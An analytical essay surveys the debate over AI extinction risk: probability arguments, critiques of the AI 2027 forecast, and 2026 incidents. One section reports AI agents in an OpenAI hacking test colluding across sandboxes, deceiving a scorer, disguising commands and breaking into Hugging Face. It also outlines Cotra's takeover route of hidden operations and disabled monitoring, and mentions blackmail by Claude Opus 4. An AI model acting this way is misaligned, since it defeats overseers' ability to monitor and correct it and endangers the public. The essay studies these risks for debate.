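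Long chains of probabilities can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination. A 2 per cent event sometimes happens, but Silver could have seen a flaw in the method beforehand. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be better than even. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The error is larger when the list also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result.

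Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks survival requires an unlikely combination of events, whereas critics take him to be saying this about catastrophe. In his view, survival needs good technical solutions, well-run AI teams and cooperation between countries, more or less all at once (philosophers would call it conjunctive), while a failure in any of several places leads to ruin (which makes ruin disjunctive). He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent.

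Several unlikely routes to doom can add up to a large risk. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance of doom.

But the routes are not independent. Using a virus, taking over a robot army and wrecking the climate all require an AI that wants to do it. Suppose the chance of building a powerful misaligned AI is 20 per cent and, if one is built, each of the ten routes has a separate 25 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is about 19 per cent instead of 40, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 20.

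The same problem affects Soares's argument about survival. If survival needs five independent things with an even chance each, it has about a 3 per cent chance. If all five depend mainly on whether the people in charge are competent, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the figure could be close to 50 per cent. Soares accepts that the odds of survival are better than the product of the separate chances. He says he would be most likely to change his mind if humanity became much more competent about AI than it is about everything else. He doubts that it will, and mentions that the American government responded to COVID by banning private tests. His 90 per cent is therefore mostly a judgement about institutions, and someone who thinks better of them can accept his reasoning and still arrive at a lower figure.

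Each side is describing part of the same argument. Every route to doom requires that people build a superintelligence, that it has goals, and that alignment fails, so those probabilities multiply. After that, any method of killing people or taking control is enough, so the chances of the different methods add up. The blogger's version includes all the methods in the last step, which it puts at 70 per cent. Showing that nanobots won't work might lower that number a little. To bring the total close to zero, a critic has to attack one of the shared steps, as Andreessen does when he denies that AI can have goals.

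### The timeline model and the missing defences

The computational physicist who had investigated Yudkowsky's diamond machines also examined the computer model behind the dates in AI 2027. The model starts from work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The model gives roughly 40 per cent of its weight to a curve in which this length starts at 15 minutes, doubles in four and a half months, and keeps doubling, each time taking 10 per cent less time than before.

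The physicist pointed out that the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and that the whole infinite series adds up to only 45 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, wherever it starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035. The model also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10 per cent figure.

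Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, checked the critique for errors before it was published. He agreed with some of it, dropped one of his arguments for the curve and released a version that allowed for uncertainty in the 10 per cent. He still disagreed about the method. Lifland and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate, partly because AI will help with the research and partly because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The physicist doubted the second reason, since AIs learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

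The forecast has held up better than the model behind it. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster over the previous few months than it had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to handle to automate coding, from three years to one year. Fast progress doesn't show that the curve was right, because a badly built model can still give a reasonable date.

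Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged the scenario's account of how AI kills people, but not its dates, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the race ending gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences about where they are, even though cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029. He estimated that better air filtering and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of one and a half. Combined, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. Sensors that read the genes of unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a weapon to spread undetected. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030,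 the second strongest can install defences like these.

Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Programmers could use superhuman AI to find holes in their software before releasing it, and people's own AIs could warn them when another AI is manipulating them. He thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that humans would win such a war easily.

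The plot partly answers Buterin's criticism. The second-strongest AI in the race ending is China's, and it makes a deal with the strongest one against the humans. By the time of the attack, the AIs have also captured the governments that would have to buy the filters. Buterin recognises that his defences need local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control, and he admits that filters don't stop mosquito-sized killer drones. His criticism works best against the idea that a powerful misaligned AI makes extinction inevitable. If several AIs of similar strength exist and some of them really work for people, the probability of the last step in the blogger's list could be much lower than 70 per cent.

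Buterin wants to slow down superintelligence and keep any one company or country from getting far ahead. The AI 2027 team has come to a similar position. In July 2026, as Axios reported, the team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI laboratories more open about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

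## Whether the stories can be tested: late 2025 to December 2026

After *AI 2027*, critics could hardly complain that nobody had written a scenario, but they could still say nobody had offered the testable hypothesis Andreessen wanted. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two months after it came out. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they open by saying their critics expect this to destroy the world.

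One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. Sable escapes from the company that made it, quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and to replace lost workers, so they keep giving it more power until it no longer needs them.

Barnett and colleagues object that the book tells stories where it ought to give evidence, and they don't discuss whether this plot would work. The book's main chapter on why AIs will be misaligned contains a dialogue between two aliens and several scenes about an invented AI named Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They want the theory to predict something about the AIs that already exist, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it can't. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence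 as proof.

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real AIs, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are human vices, and that AIs rarely show them. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the much more common good behaviour on the grounds that developers trained the AIs to seem friendly. By that logic, they say, you could suspect that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

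The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of colleagues who bring cookies, and those colleagues, unlike an AI, weren't made by rewarding millions of attempts to appear generous. Human vices aren't very reassuring either. Under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because they would probably have selfish preferences.

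The essay is also inconsistent. Barnett and colleagues say the theory makes no testable predictions, but they also say it would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the lack of such cases counts against the theory, then the theory is testable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers could make them act friendly, yet have said each time that the new evidence fits.

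### Why good behaviour today proves little

*AGI Ruin*, published three years before the Mechanize essay, gives Yudkowsky's reason for discounting good behaviour. In item 12, he says that a much more intelligent system has options a weaker one lacks, so some problems may appear only at that point, or return after engineers thought they had fixed them. In item 13, he says that many of the problems won't arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is an AI that deliberately looks aligned to deceive its makers. He reasons that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, then about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after the deception does.

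As an invented example, suppose you think a future superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or to kill everyone. If it will be safe, you think there is a 95 per cent chance that today's AIs behave well. If it will kill everyone, you put that chance at 90 per cent, because today's AIs are too weak to gain much by behaving badly. Seeing good behaviour should then lower your estimate of doom from 50 per cent to about 49. The friendliness of today's chatbots is therefore too weak as evidence to refute the theory, but it does count slightly against it, so it can't be treated as a sign of a hidden plot.

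With the same numbers, bad behaviour would raise the estimate to about 67 per cent. So Yudkowsky and Soares can give more weight to blackmail than to a million polite conversations without contradicting themselves. But they can't give the polite conversations no weight, because if seeing blackmail should make you more worried, not seeing it should make you at least slightly less worried.

Barnett and colleagues would presumably say that 90 per cent is far too high, and that an AI with alien goals would reveal them long before it was dangerous. They expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. People could find and fix problems during that period, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast you once they are fully grown, however slowly they grew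 up. Barnett and colleagues answer, reasonably, that nobody knows how dragons would behave.

Another commenter on the forum defended the book by saying that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, and that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as a toy. This is partly fair, but a valid argument still needs true premises, and what kind of goals training produces is an empirical question.

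### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check, because it gives dates. Its own authors marked the predictions for 2025 in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
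|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the team averaged its results and which forecast it compared them with. The team averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. The length of coding task that AIs can handle grew at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by the team's model, but at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

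In August the authors raised their overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, partly because AI had sped up and partly because they had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, where they had done badly. The new figure is therefore not quite comparable with the old one. They also admitted some misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen to track it, although they suspected the survey was a poor measure.

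Someone who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, and has no connection to the team, has also graded the story. They tracked 53 predictions and counted 27 as confirmed (14), ahead of schedule (3) or on track (10). Only 4 were behind, but 9 were too early to test and 13 were "emerging", a category that leaves a lot of room for judgement.

The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose staff had given the most cautious dates in the original timeline forecast, found the parallels unnerving. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, moved its forecaster's expected arrival date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The main parallel it cited was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security holes as a by-product of getting better at coding. FutureSearch matched this to a passage set in late 2025, which would make the real event a few months late.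 The Hamburg tracker matched it to a passage set in early 2027 and scored it as about a year early, so the grade depends a good deal on which passage the grader chooses.

According to the AI Futures Project, a central version of its original model predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would handle coding tasks about three working weeks long with 80 per cent reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with only 50 per cent reliability. METR used a different and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. But METR found that the length doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate going from 27 hours to three working weeks would take almost eight months.

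All of these grades measure how fast AI is improving and provide almost no evidence about whether it would turn on people. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same history until the committee votes on Agent-4, so a perfect score up to that point would support both equally.

The story does make a few predictions about how AIs behave, and one may have been too optimistic. It predicted that in 2025 AIs would no longer do anything as extreme as they had in 2023 and 2024 unless a user prompted it. The MechaHitler incident followed, but the team isn't sure whether this counts against the prediction, because users had provoked some of it.

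### Signs of a danger zone in 2026

Andreessen also asked how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 partly answered this. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the AI agents did next.

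About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have set up any such check. The agents started large joint projects to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another.

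OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

This is evidence on a question that neither Andreessen's definitions nor the thermostat example could settle. Trained systems did pursue an aim for days, and they treated the rules as obstacles. They also showed a form of deception, which is Yudkowsky's example in item 13, while well short of superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that this is the middle period they predicted, in which problems come to light while people can still fix them. But the week's delay in noticing the problem is awkward for them, because nobody could fix it during that time.

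The agents were trying to pass a test, and their deception was aimed at a scoring program, so the incident doesn't show that AI aims to kill people or take power. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which doesn't look like a drive for self-preservation. The investigation was also limited. It concentrated on a single week, and the investigators had so much material that they had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse much of it.

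Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went much further in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, measured from the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This isn't a probability, and nobody has defined the scale. But she also described a route to takeover, in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, disable the monitoring, and gradually gain control of the company's work. By then governments and armies may depend on the same systems, so the agents could seize power.

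A reader asked her what the mechanism would be, listing nanotechnology, robots, germs and nuclear weapons among the options. Her route is specific about computers and vague about the last step, but it includes a forecast that could prove wrong. In late August 2026 she expected that within six months leading agents would be able to set up such a hidden operation, so laboratories should be able to test this by the end of February 2027.

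Sceptics have read similar incidents differently. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argued that another OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare website showed a mundane danger, which the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" was making worse. Both readings can be true of the Hugging Face attack, since poor isolation allowed it and the agents' persistence is why it mattered.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. That feedback drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and a threshold set in advance is close to what Andreessen asked for. But the policy lets the company count a speed-up that it expects, and Anthropic said it based its decision on expectations for future models, not on "what we have observed from current models". The statement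 is evidence that a leading developer takes the scenario's rapid AI progress seriously, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting AI would be hostile.

### Pinker, Alexander and the problem of betting on extinction

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, and suggested that any bet between them should be on verifiable predictions.

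In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that Pinker already had a poor record of predictions. In 2022 Gary Marcus had noticed that AIs couldn't add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander said bigger models would fix this, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Alexander says his argument assumes only that each generation of AI will be more intelligent than the last, until one passes human level.

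He clearly won that test. But the test, like the grades for *AI 2027*, measured what AI can do. Pinker mainly argued that intelligence is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Successes in mathematics don't refute this, because mathematics doesn't require laboratory work, which an AI would probably need to design a plague.

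In November, Pinker (2026) returned with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the bioweapons and drones from the end of *AI 2027*. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, then jokes that the authors' most likely year, 2027, is about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes puts the deaths in mid-2030.

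Pinker's complaint about the odds is harder to answer. The satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes his description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Pinker compares Alexander's odds with the betting market on whether Marco Rubio will win the Republican nomination in 2028. The Rubio bets will pay out in 2028, but nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction and, as with Coxon's warning, survival wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. A figure like Alexander's can still help people decide what to do, as a surgeon's estimate does, but surgeons can base their estimates on records of earlier patients.

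People can bet on the intermediate steps in these stories. One commenter on the Mechanize essay offers bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, or against what they supposedly imply. Cotra's forecast about hidden operations would also be a good subject for a bet, if the two sides could agree on how to test it.

Marcus focuses less on the odds of extinction than on how AI would cause it. In his September reply to Jacob Coxon's warning, he allows that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. But he argues that even a superintelligence with a motive would need some way to kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone worried about AI explain how it would do so with "nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its explanation of this weak and unconvincing. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines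 seem to know nothing about how wars work.

This fairly describes much of the literature, though RAND's team did the kind of work Marcus wants and couldn't rule out extinction. His demand also leaves out permanent loss of control, which counts as doom.

The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers has moved the other way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 that was never released. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now sees most of his old objections as the start of a debate in which the replies, and the replies to those, have existed for years. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and thought it was better than the reviews had led him to expect. He also points readers to a paper by Andrew Critch and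 Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because of that uncertainty and because he wants more people to work on the question. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right, but nobody can measure whether an institute has cut the risk by 0.1 points or not at all.
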